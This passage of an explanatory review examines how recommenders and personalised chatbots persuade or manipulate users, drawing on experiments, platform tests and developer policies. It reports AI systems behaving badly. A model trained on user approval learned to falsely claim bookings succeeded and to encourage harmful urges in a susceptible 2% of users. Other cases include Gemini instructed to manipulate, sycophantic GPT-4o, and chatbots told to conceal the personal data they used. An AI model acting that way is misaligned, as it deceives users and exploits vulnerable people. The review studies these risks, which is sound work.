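| Changed sides: health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 |
| Put up money: policy | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 |
| Put up money: finance | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 |
| Put up money: health | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 |

An odds ratio compares the odds of something happening in two groups. In finance, 327 people changed sides after talking to the manipulative version and 175 did not, which gives odds of 1.87. For the cards, 153 changed sides and 282 did not, which gives odds of 0.54. Dividing the first odds by the second gives an odds ratio of 3.44. The effects on money were smaller than the effects on opinion, and only those in finance were statistically significant.

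The finance result is large, but it doesn't show that Gemini manipulated people into bad investments. Conversation may have helped them understand the funds better than cards did, and they had a dollar or less at stake. In health, Akbulut and colleagues suggest that safety training may have made Gemini duller and that the cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like customer reviews. Results in India also differed from those in the other two countries on most measures, so an effect found among Americans may not hold elsewhere.

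### Why more manipulation did not mean more success

The researchers used another LLM to look for eight manipulative cues in the policy conversations, including appeals to guilt, false promises and false urgency. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of Gemini's responses when it had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only the hidden goal. Yet these two versions changed people's minds about equally often.

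One likely reason is that both versions also gave arguments and information, which may account for most of the persuasion. Another is that different cues had opposite effects. People were less likely to be persuaded in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely in those where it spoke ill of some group or cast doubt on other sources of information. Adding all the cues together hides this difference.

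These are correlations, so the cause could also run the other way. Gemini may have used fear because someone was already resisting, which would make fear look ineffective even if it helped a little. Errors in counting the cues also weaken any correlation. The LLM that counted them was correct in about 95% of clear cases but agreed with human judges on only 57% of difficult ones.

Shen and colleagues found much the same in 1,035 conversations about everyday problems, such as loneliness or whether to start investing. They applied nine measures from existing tools for detecting manipulation and related behaviour, and eight had almost no relation to how much people's beliefs changed. The measure most closely related to belief change, a general rating of persuasiveness, had a correlation of only 0.14 with it.

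### Reading the body during a conversation

A person's state changes during a conversation, even though their personality profile stays the same. In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a chatbot was more persuasive when it secretly received signals from people's bodies. This experiment comes closer than most to choosing the right moment to persuade someone, although the chatbot adjusted what it said, not when it said it.

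The study's 24 participants wore a virtual-reality headset that measured heart rate and pupil size. Each had four conversations of six to eight minutes with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions the participant had chosen. In two of the conversations, the software sent the chatbot a measure of how much these signals had varied during each turn. It also instructed the chatbot to work out the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals.

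While the sensing was secret, participants rated the adaptive chatbot 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness and the ordinary one 2.33. Across all four conversations, participants moved towards the chatbot's position in 53% of conversations with sensing and 26% of those without.

The differences are large, but their cause is uncertain. When the researchers turned off the sensing, they also removed the instruction to infer the person's state and adapt to it. The adaptive chatbot also asked fewer questions (68% of its replies contained a question mark, compared with 92% for the ordinary one), so it may have persuaded people by sounding more confident, regardless of their heart readings. To check, researchers could keep the instruction but give the chatbot another person's signals. If it persuaded people just as well, the body readings would not be the reason.

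Halfway through, the researchers told participants about the sensing. The adaptive chatbot's advantage in the ratings then shrank from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence that its advantage in changing opinions shrank too. Since the announcement always came after two conversations, participants may also have been tired or used to the chatbot by then. The pattern fits *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, in which political advertisements matched to personality remained more persuasive despite pop-up warnings about the targeting.

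### Small averages and large audiences

If we accept the beauty campaign's result, matching produced about 5.3 more purchases for every 100,000 people. Almost everyone who saw the advertisements bought nothing either way. But if a company reached 100 million people, the same effect would produce about 5,300 more purchases, so matching would be profitable even though its effect on a typical person was nearly zero.

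Simchon and colleagues make a similar calculation for politics. They count people as persuaded if they rate an advertisement above 3 out of 5 for persuasiveness, and estimate that better matching would persuade 2,490 more people out of every 100,000. That would be enough to matter in a close election if those people changed their votes, but someone can rate an advertisement as persuasive without changing their vote.

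An average also doesn't show how the effect is spread across people. Matz and colleagues warn that a company could aim casino advertisements at people whose traits are associated with problem gambling. Suppose such a campaign reached 10 million people and increased their losses by an average of 10 cents each, or $1 million in total. Everyone might have lost 10 cents, which would hardly matter, or 1,000 people might have lost $1,000 each while nobody else lost anything. In the second case, an experiment with 1,000 randomly chosen participants would have only about a one in ten chance of including anyone who was harmed.

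Real responses vary widely. In Shen and colleagues' conversations, the median change in belief was close to zero, but people's ratings moved up or down by an average of 15.7 points out of 100. Some of that movement is probably just people placing the slider inconsistently, but a few people could still have changed their beliefs a great deal.

A personality profile may not be much help in finding those people. Shen and colleagues asked four LLMs to predict how far each participant's belief would move, with and without a profile that included Big Five scores, moral values and life goals. GPT-4o's predictions correlated with the real changes at 0.46 without the profile and 0.45 with it. Only one of the four models improved noticeably with the profile. A recommender could find vulnerable people without one, just as Priya's found that she would watch diet videos. If it showed casino advertisements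 widely and learned from the clicks, the 1,000 heavy gamblers would soon see more of them.

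## What changes when the recommender is a chatbot that remembers its user?

Maya could close the video app and ask a chatbot what to do on Saturday. The LLM behind a chatbot normally has no record of individual users, because the same model answers millions of people. When the chatbot appears to remember something about Maya, its software has usually added that information as text to her request before the model processes it.

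That text can come from old conversations. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had an LLM note what it had learned about the user after each conversation and merge this with its earlier notes. The next conversation began with the merged summary. They told the LLM to record details, such as fond childhood memories of eating fondue rather than just a liking for fondue. Other systems keep the old conversations and search them. In *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested one that first decides whether a question needs any memories, then fetches the three passages that best match the question.

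Users can also write a profile themselves, for example in ChatGPT's custom instructions, or connect accounts such as their email or calendar. Training the model further for each person is more thorough. In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) argues that summaries lose detail and mainly affect the surface of an answer, while training can change more. Developers can limit the resources this takes by giving each person a small add-on to the shared model, and one existing system serves thousands of these add-ons from a single chip.

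None of these methods requires a personality score. Maya's summary might record that she runs (an interest), that her bicycle broke (an event), that she felt miserable in March (a state) and that she calls herself cautious (a trait). The model receives all of these as sentences, so one bad week can look like a lasting trait unless the software dates or deletes old notes.

### What a conversation adds

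The video app could only guess whether Maya would like lake swimming, but a chatbot can ask her. If she says that deep water frightens her, it can explain that beginners stay where they can stand, and she can decide whether that reassures her. But the same ability to answer objections could help the chatbot talk her out of a sensible objection.

A chatbot also tends to show fewer alternatives than a feed. Maya can scroll past the first video in a feed to see what else there is, but if a chatbot names only one activity, she doesn't find out what it left out. The company can't learn this from her behaviour either, because it can record which videos she skips but not how she would have responded to activities the chatbot never mentioned.

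### One request, two answers

Maya, a hypothetical user, types "suggest something new for my weekend". The chatbot's notes record that she likes trail running, is short of money until payday and is nervous about deep water. They also record that late one night two weeks ago, she wrote that her friends seemed to have drifted away.

A good answer might be: "Here are three ideas, starting with the one closest to what you already do. There's an orienteering event in the woods on Saturday. The lake has a cheap beginners' swim where you can stand up the whole way, though you may want to skip it if deep water still bothers you. Or you could try a free pottery class, which is unrelated to anything you've told me. Would you rather go alone or with other people?"

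A steering answer might be: "I know exactly what someone as sensitive as you needs. After what happened with your friends, a group would only drain you. There's a solo retreat with two places left, and I can book it now. Come back on Sunday night and tell me everything."

The second answer uses more of what Maya has confided, and she might well rate it higher. But it turns a remark from one bad night into a personality trait, then uses that trait to rule out company, which may be what she is missing. It ignores her budget, hurries her and brings her back to the chatbot afterwards. She has no way of knowing whether the retreat pays a commission. The first answer shows her which notes it relied on, so she can correct them, and it includes a suggestion that could not have come from her notes.

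### Five days of relationship advice

One worry is that people will grow attached to a chatbot that remembers them. Akbulut and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested this with 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. Topics included how to set boundaries and plan a difficult talk. The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three versions of the chatbot. One had no information about the user, one had summaries of the user's earlier conversations, and one had a persona written from a long questionnaire on Big Five traits, hobbies, values, politics and recent life events.

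The researchers registered their main tests in advance, so they could not report only the results that looked interesting. In these tests, neither kind of personalisation made people feel closer to the chatbot, say they had confided more, or regret what they had shared. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, but at about the same rate in all three groups.

To measure over-reliance, the researchers asked people to list unusual uses for a paperclip and paid them for plausible ones. An AI assistant offered ten plausible suggestions, such as resetting a router, and ten impossible ones, such as extending a wifi signal. Neither personalised group accepted more impossible suggestions than the control group. In an exploratory comparison, people whose chatbot had a memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more than the control group, a difference of 0.17 standard deviations.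 Accepting a good suggestion is not over-reliance, and the researchers did not correct their exploratory results for multiple comparisons. The result is at most a hint that trust built in one kind of conversation can carry over to another task.

Other exploratory results were mixed. After the first session, people in both personalised groups said they were less inclined to follow the chatbot's advice than people in the control group did. The difference was 0.35 standard deviations for the memory group and 0.41 for the questionnaire group. The researchers suggest that the chatbot may have seemed presumptuous because it knew so much so soon. This can't explain the result for the memory group, whose chatbot had nothing to remember on the first day. Both personalised chatbots also had extra instructions on how to tailor their answers, which seem a more likely cause. The gap narrowed over time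 for the questionnaire group, but at the reported rate about half of it would have remained on the fifth day.

Memory may also have led people to reveal more about themselves than they realised. The number of personal statements in their messages grew faster than in the control group's, although they did not describe their conversations as more intimate.

One registered outcome, comfort with asking other people for advice, did differ between groups. By the end, it had fallen in the control and memory groups, while the questionnaire group's comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. The questionnaire group's difference from the control group was statistically significant only for experts. The researchers speculate that a chatbot with a file of facts feels like a machine, while one that recalls yesterday's conversation feels more like a person and so replaces people more easily. However,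 the memory group did no worse than the control group, whose chatbot remembered nothing.

The study was designed to detect differences of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it is good evidence that memory doesn't cause a large increase in attachment within a week. Dependence could still build up over months, as the chatbot gathers notes on a person's divorce, debts and arguments with their mother. The participants were also paid to discuss set topics, and the chatbot had nothing to sell. In a pilot, it sometimes made conversations more emotional, so the researchers instructed it not to. Akbulut and colleagues also describe an earlier trial in which access to past chats had no effect on people's social and emotional health, but did make them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend than as a tool.

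### Fewer options and more agreement

People can report how a chatbot made them feel, but they can't judge suggestions it never made. Wang and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Illinois, measured these omissions in 13 LLMs. They combined 50 invented or Reddit-based users with 100 requests for advice, and gathered the models' answers into a pool of about 20 options per request. An LLM then marked which options would be useful to each user, and the researchers calculated

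share of useful options = useful options the model recommended / all options useful to that user

The test had four conditions: no personal information, a profile, retrieved memories, and both a profile and memories. The profiles covered ten attributes, including age, job, health, mood and preferences, but no personality traits.

A separate test measured flattery. An LLM judge scored how neutral each answer stayed when the user had a stated preference, from 0 for complete drift towards that preference to 100 for none. Five of the models scored as follows:

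| Model | Useful options, no personal information | Useful options, with profile | Neutrality, no personal information | Neutrality, with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 87% | 34% | 76 | 10 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 87% | 47% | 100 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 40% | 49 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 37% | 55 | 1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 78% | 50% | 100 | 47 |

Across all 13 models, adding a profile cut the average share of useful options from 81% to 43%. Memories alone usually lowered the share less. With GPT-5.4, for example, they reduced it to 66%.

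The measure counts only options judged useful to that user, and what the models left out depended on attributes such as gender, age and physical health. Maya may still prefer three good ideas to twelve. But if a chatbot tells a 30-year-old about the orienteering event and a fit 65-year-old only about the garden centre, the older person has lost an option because of a stereotype. This matters most to people who want something new, because the options furthest from a profile are probably the easiest to drop.

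The flattery depended heavily on the user's stated preference. When the researchers changed that preference from A to B, 94.8% of the answers switched too.

These figures probably overstate what happens in ordinary use. The researchers invented the memories and added conversations close to the subject of each question to make the models more likely to use them. In the flattery test, they chose questions that a model could answer without knowing anything about the user, so personal information was unlikely to help. LLMs did most of the judging, although six people who checked a sample agreed with 84% to 90% of the verdicts. The 13 models are also older than the best now available.

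Telling a model to first consider whether it needed the personal information worked well against irrelevant remarks about the user, but less well against narrowing. A model can stop mentioning Maya's age and still use it to choose activities. When GPT-5.4-mini had both a profile and memories, the instruction raised its share of useful options only from 39% to 45%.

### Training on approval

Flattery can also come from training. Chatbot companies collect thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users, and training a model to get more thumbs-ups can teach it to say whatever earns them. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama 3 8B, a small model that had already had safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other LLMs, and the researchers trained it towards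 answers that got a thumbs-up and away from those that got a thumbs-down.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In one setting, the model's attempts to book a trip failed, and users disliked hearing about errors. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to discourage the trip by asking whether the user really wanted to go to New York in such weather. In another setting, users talked about urges such as wanting to take drugs, and the model learned to encourage the users who rewarded it for doing so.

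The researchers then made only a few of the users in this second setting susceptible. Background notes implied that these people were gullible or depended too much on the chatbot, and that the others were independent. Even when only 2% were susceptible, the model learned to encourage them and behave properly with everyone else. Some invented approval rates show why:

| What the model does | Approval from the 98% | Approval from the 2% | Overall approval |
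|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 80% | 30% | 79.0% |
| Encourages everyone's urges | 10% | 90% | 11.6% |
| Encourages only susceptible users | 80% | 90% | 80.2% |

If the model encouraged everyone, its ratings would fall sharply and a company would notice. Encouraging only susceptible users raises overall approval by 1.2 points, which would look like a small improvement. To do this, the model must be able to tell which users are susceptible, and remembering their personal conversations would help.

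The trained models often did no worse than before on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Using another LLM to remove bad conversations from the training data helped in some settings, but in others the model learned subtler forms of manipulation. The experiment shows that a model can learn to target a small group without anyone intending it. How many real people would reward bad advice remains unknown, because the researchers set up the simulated users to do so.

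OpenAI had a milder version of this problem with real users. In April 2025 it withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, within days of release because the update flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. The company later said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

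### Should a model learn what each person prefers?

Despite these dangers, there is a serious case for training models on individual preferences. Developers usually combine many people's judgments into one reward. Gârbacea notes that if 60% of people prefer direct answers and 40% prefer careful qualifications, a model trained this way will be direct with everyone. People in the minority on several such questions get a model that suits them badly on all of them, and these people are more likely to belong to groups under-represented in the training data, such as those outside Western countries. Gârbacea cites gains of 15% to 30% from personalised models on a benchmark of personalised writing tasks, though higher scores on these tasks don't show that personalisation improves people's lives.

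Gârbacea also warns that a model with information about a user's values, biases and emotional weak points could choose the arguments most likely to overcome that user's resistance. Over time it might shift the user's preferences in ways that suit the company, while appearing to do what the user wants. Gârbacea calls this "preference laundering".

Gârbacea replies that treating everyone alike is also manipulation, because it pushes people towards the majority's norms, and that limits on personalisation can make the risks manageable. The first reply is weak because anyone can discover which way a uniform model pushes people by questioning it. A personalised model can treat 2% of its users differently, and an outsider who questions it will probably see only how it treats the rest.

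The proposed limits are more useful. A model could freely adapt its tone, level of detail and assumptions about what the person knows. It would need safeguards, including openness and user control, for sensitive subjects or vulnerable people. It would have to give everyone the same facts and safety information. Under these rules, the chatbot could use Maya's love of running with little restriction, but would need to be much more careful with what she said about her friends.

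### Advertisements

Advertising gives a chatbot company a reason to use what it knows about its users to benefit advertisers. In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. It promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence the answers, and said users could turn off personalised advertising. The next month, Anthropic said Claude would remain free of advertisements.

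Separating advertisements from answers prevents the most obvious abuse, in which the chatbot praises the retreat because the retreat has paid. But the company still benefits from longer conversations, which leave room for more advertisements. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) addresses this by saying that the company aims to optimise answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time spent chatting that does them no good.

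Outsiders can easily check whether an advertisement is labelled, but it is harder to check whether the chatbot's answers are independent of advertising, because each person gets different answers. Researchers could create pairs of accounts with identical histories, one on a plan with advertisements and one without, and count how often the chatbot mentions advertisers' products in each.

### What developers say their models should do

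OpenAI's public Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) commits not to let its models be used for manipulation on a large scale or to undermine people's autonomy. In OpenAI's own products, personalisation may override only the weakest rules, such as a default style. OpenAI encourages other companies that build chatbots on its models to follow this limit on personalisation, but doesn't require it.

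A year later the company reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values*, 2026). The commitment on manipulation did not change, according to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The new version warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which the thumbs-up ratings had encouraged, and against one that privately decides what someone really wants. If Maya is about to send an angry email, the model can suggest that she might regret it, but it should not treat its prediction of her regret as her decision.

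A new part of the document covers memory. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), from a German technology site, describes its main rules:

- The model should not use a piece of personal information just because it is available.
- It should not treat a single request as a lasting preference.
- It should distinguish what the user said from what it inferred, and an inferred preference must never override an explicit instruction from the user.
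- It should answer questions about how it used personal information fully and accurately.

The last rule would prevent one practice in the Google DeepMind experiment, where the researchers told both personalised chatbots not to reveal that they had a summary or questionnaire, and to work the information in unobtrusively. For example, the chatbot was to call the library a good, quiet place to study without adding that the user liked quiet places. This makes the conversation smoother, but users can't correct an assumption they don't know about, and OpenAI's rule helps only if they think to ask.

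Anthropic publishes a similar document for Claude, called a constitution. Mowshowitz notes that it relies more on character and virtue than OpenAI's, which relies on principles and rules. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic writes that Claude should not flatter people or try to increase engagement or reliance. It wants people to return to Claude only as they would to a trusted friend, because it does them good and not because they feel compelled.

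Both documents describe the companies' aims. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, and neither document gives outsiders a way to measure how often a model falls short. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's document have obvious answers, so they give little guidance on difficult cases. In one such example, a model that knows a user is pregnant should not reveal it in a message to her colleagues. It is harder to say what the chatbot should do with Maya's remark about her friends. She did say it, and it is relevant to what she might enjoy this weekend. Mentioning it could help her admit that she wants company, or it could make her feel that only the chatbot listens to her.

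## Which design safeguards have been tried, and do they work?

Platforms and researchers have tested several safeguards on real users: changing the ranking formula, giving people controls, switching personalisation off, and letting outsiders inspect or replace the ranking. Some of the results are public. Companies also have written rules for their chatbots, but these are hard to check from outside.

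### Adding other signals to the score

If engagement is the wrong goal, the obvious remedy is to put something else into the formula. A platform might use

score = engagement + w₁ × predicted satisfaction + w₂ × cross-group approval

Engagement here is the weighted sum of predicted actions that gave the angry clip about cyclists 0.30 and the review of running shoes 0.25. Predicted satisfaction is the chance that Maya would call the video worth her time if the app asked her. Cross-group approval is high when people who usually disagree both like something. One simple version takes the lower of two approval rates, so if 70% of cyclists and 5% of motorists like the clip, it gets 0.05. The table uses invented values for these signals and adds a video about lake swimming for beginners:

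| Video | Engagement | Satisfaction | Cross-group approval | Score with w₁ = 0, w₂ = 0 | Score with w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0 | Score with w₁ = 0.2, w₂ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Angry clip | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Shoe review | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.41 |
| Lake swimming | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

The clip ranks first on engagement alone. The review overtakes it once w₁ passes about 0.17, and cross-group approval then moves the swimming video from last place to first. Choosing the weights is partly guesswork. Cunningham and colleagues report that real formulas often have hundreds of terms, and that platforms disagree on how to find the weights that would keep the most users in the long run.

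In 2020, Facebook tried the satisfaction term on political posts for 15 days. It added a prediction of whether people would call a post worth their time, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. But a company has some room to get the answer it wants by choosing the question. Former Facebook employees say it chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation.

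Platforms also score items for quality the same way for every user, for instance by marking down clickbait or copied posts. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg justified this by writing that posts close to breaking Facebook's rules tend to get more engagement, even from people who later say they dislike them. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity Significantly Increases Perceived Respect* (2024) found that a similar approach made news comments seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting. However, users seldom get a say in what counts as quality.

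Cross-group approval avoids some of that difficulty because the users do the judging. In an internal Facebook study, comments that appealed to a politically mixed audience tended to be much better than those that appealed to one side. Twitter used the same idea for corrections that users attach to misleading posts, and people rated corrections with mixed support as more helpful. The method probably suits political posts better than posts about hobbies. The simple version above would give a low score to a bell-ringing video that most people on both sides ignore, even if it were what one lonely viewer needed.

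None of these changes has had a large measured effect on people's lives. Cunningham and colleagues report that changes to ranking usually move broad outcomes such as wellbeing by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a new ranking meant to favour "meaningful social interactions", and found no difference in general wellbeing between people who had it and people who had gone six months without it.

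But an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users. Cunningham and colleagues point out that diet videos may be fine for many people but harmful to someone with an eating disorder, a case much like Priya's. They also describe a change at YouTube that aimed to reduce "unhealthy" viewing among the 5% of users who saw the most of it, instead of improving the average. For Priya, that is a better target than any of the averages above.

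### Five alternative rankings, tested for six months

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge tested alternatives without the platforms' help. Stray and colleagues had participants install a browser extension that caught the first 30 to 50 posts Facebook, X or Reddit was about to show them. It sent these to the researchers' server, which reordered, removed or added posts before they appeared. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 and compared the platforms' own ranking with five others:

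- moving up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning
- doing the same, and also moving down insults and outrage
- replacing political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans
- replacing political posts with ones that an LLM judged valuable to both parties
- adding news on the user's usual topics from 95 outlets of varied politics

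The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap narrowed by about 1.5 points, equal to roughly two and a half years of the average increase in the United States. Only the ranking that moved insults down (0.042 standard deviations) and the one that added news (0.044) had statistically significant effects on their own.

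The researchers had registered ten outcomes in advance, so one or two modest results could be luck, but an earlier experiment makes that less likely. *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) reports the ten-day test on X in which a browser extension showed people less political hostility, and the gap narrowed by 2.1 points.

Time spent on the platforms changed little. People spent 22 fewer seconds a day on Facebook and 12 fewer on Reddit, but 19 more on X, which suggests that X's ranking was not the best available even for its own business.

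Users also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 standard deviations, mainly because of the rankings that added news or challenged stereotypes. Both kinds of ranking put unfamiliar posts into people's feeds, and the researchers suspect these posts displaced ones people valued. A recommender meant to broaden people's lives may have the same problem, since it also has to show them things they didn't ask for.

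The extension worked only on computers, while most people use social media on their phones, so changing a platform's ranking everywhere might have larger effects. The experiment measured political feeling and general experience, but didn't test whether a different ranking helps people find activities they come to love.

### Buttons and topic lists

A platform can let people correct its guesses about what they want, but few do. Most platforms told Cunningham and colleagues that only a few percent of their users use any ranking controls other than following accounts. Defaults matter far more. When Meta let people hide the number of likes on posts, 0.72% did so, but 35% left the numbers hidden when Meta hid them by default and let people bring them back.

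Buttons for dismissing posts can improve everyone's feed even if few people use them. Facebook trained a model on clicks of the cross that dismisses a post, and used it to predict which posts other people would dislike. People's ratings of posts as worth their time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory posts became 8% to 10% less common. Organised groups can abuse such buttons to bury posts they oppose, so some platforms limit how much any one person's clicks count.

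It is less clear whether a button works for the person who presses it. TikTok users complain that the app keeps showing them similar videos after they press "Not Interested", including videos that may harm them. Kaplan and colleagues, who developed a way to audit TikTok's mobile app with automated accounts, point out that even a control with a detectable effect may change the feed less than users expect. If Priya dismisses one diet video and then gets eight a day instead of ten, an auditor would conclude that the button had an effect, but she would still think it had failed.

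Your Algorithm, a prominent recent control on Instagram, lets users edit their list of topics and name topics they want to see less of. Social Media Today reports that Instagram first tested the feature on short videos in October 2025, then extended it to the Explore page in April 2026 and later to the main feed.

Instagram's algorithm control doesn't let people ask for fewer advertisements (Engadget, *Instagram wants you to personalize your Reels algorithm for 2026*) or for more posts from accounts they already follow (Bell, 2026, *You can personalize your Instagram algorithm now*). The company tested more features in June 2026, but Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram tests more algorithm controls*, thought they still left out some of users' biggest requests. Users can therefore correct the company's picture of their interests but can't change its commercial choices. Maya, for example, can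 tell Instagram that she prefers swimming to bicycles, but not that she would rather see posts from her friends than either.

Meta's *User Control* also lists feeds that show friends' activity and, on Threads, custom feeds built around topics or people that users choose. A list of features doesn't show how many people use them or how much their feeds change when they do.

LLMs may make controls more flexible, because people can say what they want in their own words. The workshop's participants saw promise in this, but doubted that people who won't press a button will write whole sentences. Menus, by contrast, can offer too many preset options. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) describes a tool that lets people reorder their feeds by 78 values, such as wisdom and usefulness, and few users will want to set that many.

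### Profiles that people can read and edit

A user model written in ordinary language is easier to correct than a list of numbers. In the system tested in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026), a user can delete a wrongly inferred dislike of a type of film or add a liking for horror. *SteerEval* (2026) also reports that in most earlier studies, recommenders based on written profiles were about as accurate as existing systems, and sometimes more accurate.

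Editing a profile may not change the recommendations, though. If Maya deletes "bicycle repair" from her profile but the ranking model still uses her viewing history, bicycle recommendations will soon return. *CLEAR* (2026) is designed to prevent this by giving a user's edits lasting priority over the system's own inferences and applying them at every stage, from gathering candidate items to deciding how often to show them. A company could test any editable profile by changing one line and counting how many recommendations change.

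Google's interest personas are already readable, but Wang and colleagues describe letting users refine them as future work. Their survey suggests users would find plenty to fix, since the personas sometimes missed a main interest or listed the same one twice.

Editing a profile can also limit discovery. If Maya deletes everything she doesn't recognise as her own taste, she loses the suggestions most likely to surprise her. The profile could have two lists, one of known interests that she controls and another of new things the app could try suggesting.

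Explaining a suggestion may help people accept something new. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that notes such as "person X also clicked Y" made people return more often and explore more new content. The platform attributed this to the notes being social, so they may have worked like a friend's endorsement rather than by helping people understand the system.

### Which guesses people accept

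People can correct a chatbot's guesses about them only if they can see those guesses. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that reads a person's exported ChatGPT conversations, draws inferences about that person and shows the messages behind each one. Eighteen regular users rated 215 of these inferences. They picked about half themselves, and the tool picked the rest, the ones it scored as most sensitive.

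The 18 participants were more curious than upset. They rated 77% of the inferences as accurate, and their average comfort was 4 out of 5, but 14 of them were uncomfortable with at least one inference.

Some of these inferences were wrong. One person had pasted in a job advertisement, and the tool mistook a detail in it for a fact about them. Other inferences were right but unwelcome. When the tool inferred that one woman might be socially isolated, as a chatbot might from Maya's remark about her friends, she said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She hadn't expected anyone to be able to work that out from what she had typed. Inferences that were both surprising and intrusive had an average comfort rating of only 1.7.

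Comfort also depended on who would use the inference:

| Who uses it, and for what | Average comfort, out of 5 |
|---|---|
| The chatbot company, to improve conversations | 3.75 |
| Advertisers, to choose advertisements | 2.58 |
| Other companies' tools, to act for the user | 2.34 |

People were most willing to share inferences about their interests and least willing to share those about their relationships. Their willingness to share inferences about personality traits followed no consistent pattern. The study had few participants, who were used to AI, and the inferences came from the researchers' tool, so they may differ from ChatGPT's own. Each question also paired a recipient with a purpose, so we can't tell from the ratings which of the two bothered people.

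The interviews suggest that a single switch for all of a chatbot's memory poorly fits what people want. Participants wanted to correct false inferences, stop some true ones from being shared further, and let others expire with the task that produced them. Monteiro and colleagues propose showing people the evidence for each new inference and letting them accept or reject it. That would suit people interested in reviewing what a chatbot infers about them, but most people ignore far simpler controls. A company would therefore still need cautious defaults, such as not passing an inference to advertisers unless the user agrees.

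### Switching personalisation off

A chronological feed shows the newest posts first, usually from accounts the person follows, and needs no model of their tastes. In the largest published test, run in 2020, people given a chronological feed spent less time on Facebook and Instagram, and their political attitudes didn't measurably change (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023, *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*).

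Their feeds did change, and in some ways got worse. Political posts became more common on both platforms, and posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. On Facebook, people also saw less abusive language and more content from moderate friends. Feeds can get worse partly because a platform's ranking includes its quality filters, so switching off the ranking can remove some of that protection. Twitter similarly found that users it had kept on a chronological feed since 2016 saw about 8% more "marginally abusive" posts a day.

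People may use a platform much less. Those Twitter users saw about 38% fewer posts a day. In September 2026 Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, said that engagement can fall by as much as half on a chronological feed and that satisfaction drops sharply, because companies, brands and publishers fill the feed.

Constantin (2026), in *Instagram’s head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, replies that Australian legislators hope to reduce time on the app with a planned law that would make platforms prompt users to switch ranking off. She accepts Mosseri's point about brands but adds that brands post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it. The fall in satisfaction is a better objection than the fall in engagement, if the company's surveys confirm it.

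Switching the algorithm off doesn't restore the feed a person would have had without it. Gauthier and colleagues moved some people to X's algorithmic feed for seven weeks, then looked at their chronological feeds. These contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had stayed on the chronological setting, because the people who were moved had followed new accounts in the meantime. An effective opt-out would also need to show people which accounts they began to follow at the algorithm's suggestion and let them unfollow those accounts all at once.

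A chronological feed is also a poor way to find anything new. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated one that showed people only accounts they had already retweeted. People retweeted less on average, although engagement rose in about a third of the months. They also spread their attention more evenly over those accounts. That may be fairer to the people they follow, but such a feed would not introduce them to anyone new.

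People who choose chronological feeds often like them. In *Understanding Decentralized Social Feed Curation on Mastodon* (2025), users of Mastodon, a network with mostly chronological feeds, said they preferred them to feeds ranked for engagement, though some missed having the most relevant posts at the top.

### Audits and long comparisons

Outsiders can test a recommender by running automated accounts that behave like different users. An auditor might set up two teenage accounts that differ only in how long they watch diet videos, then compare their feeds after a week. But automated accounts behave less naturally than people do, and *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) found that earlier audits were hard to reproduce and that their findings soon went out of date. Auditors therefore have to keep repeating their tests.

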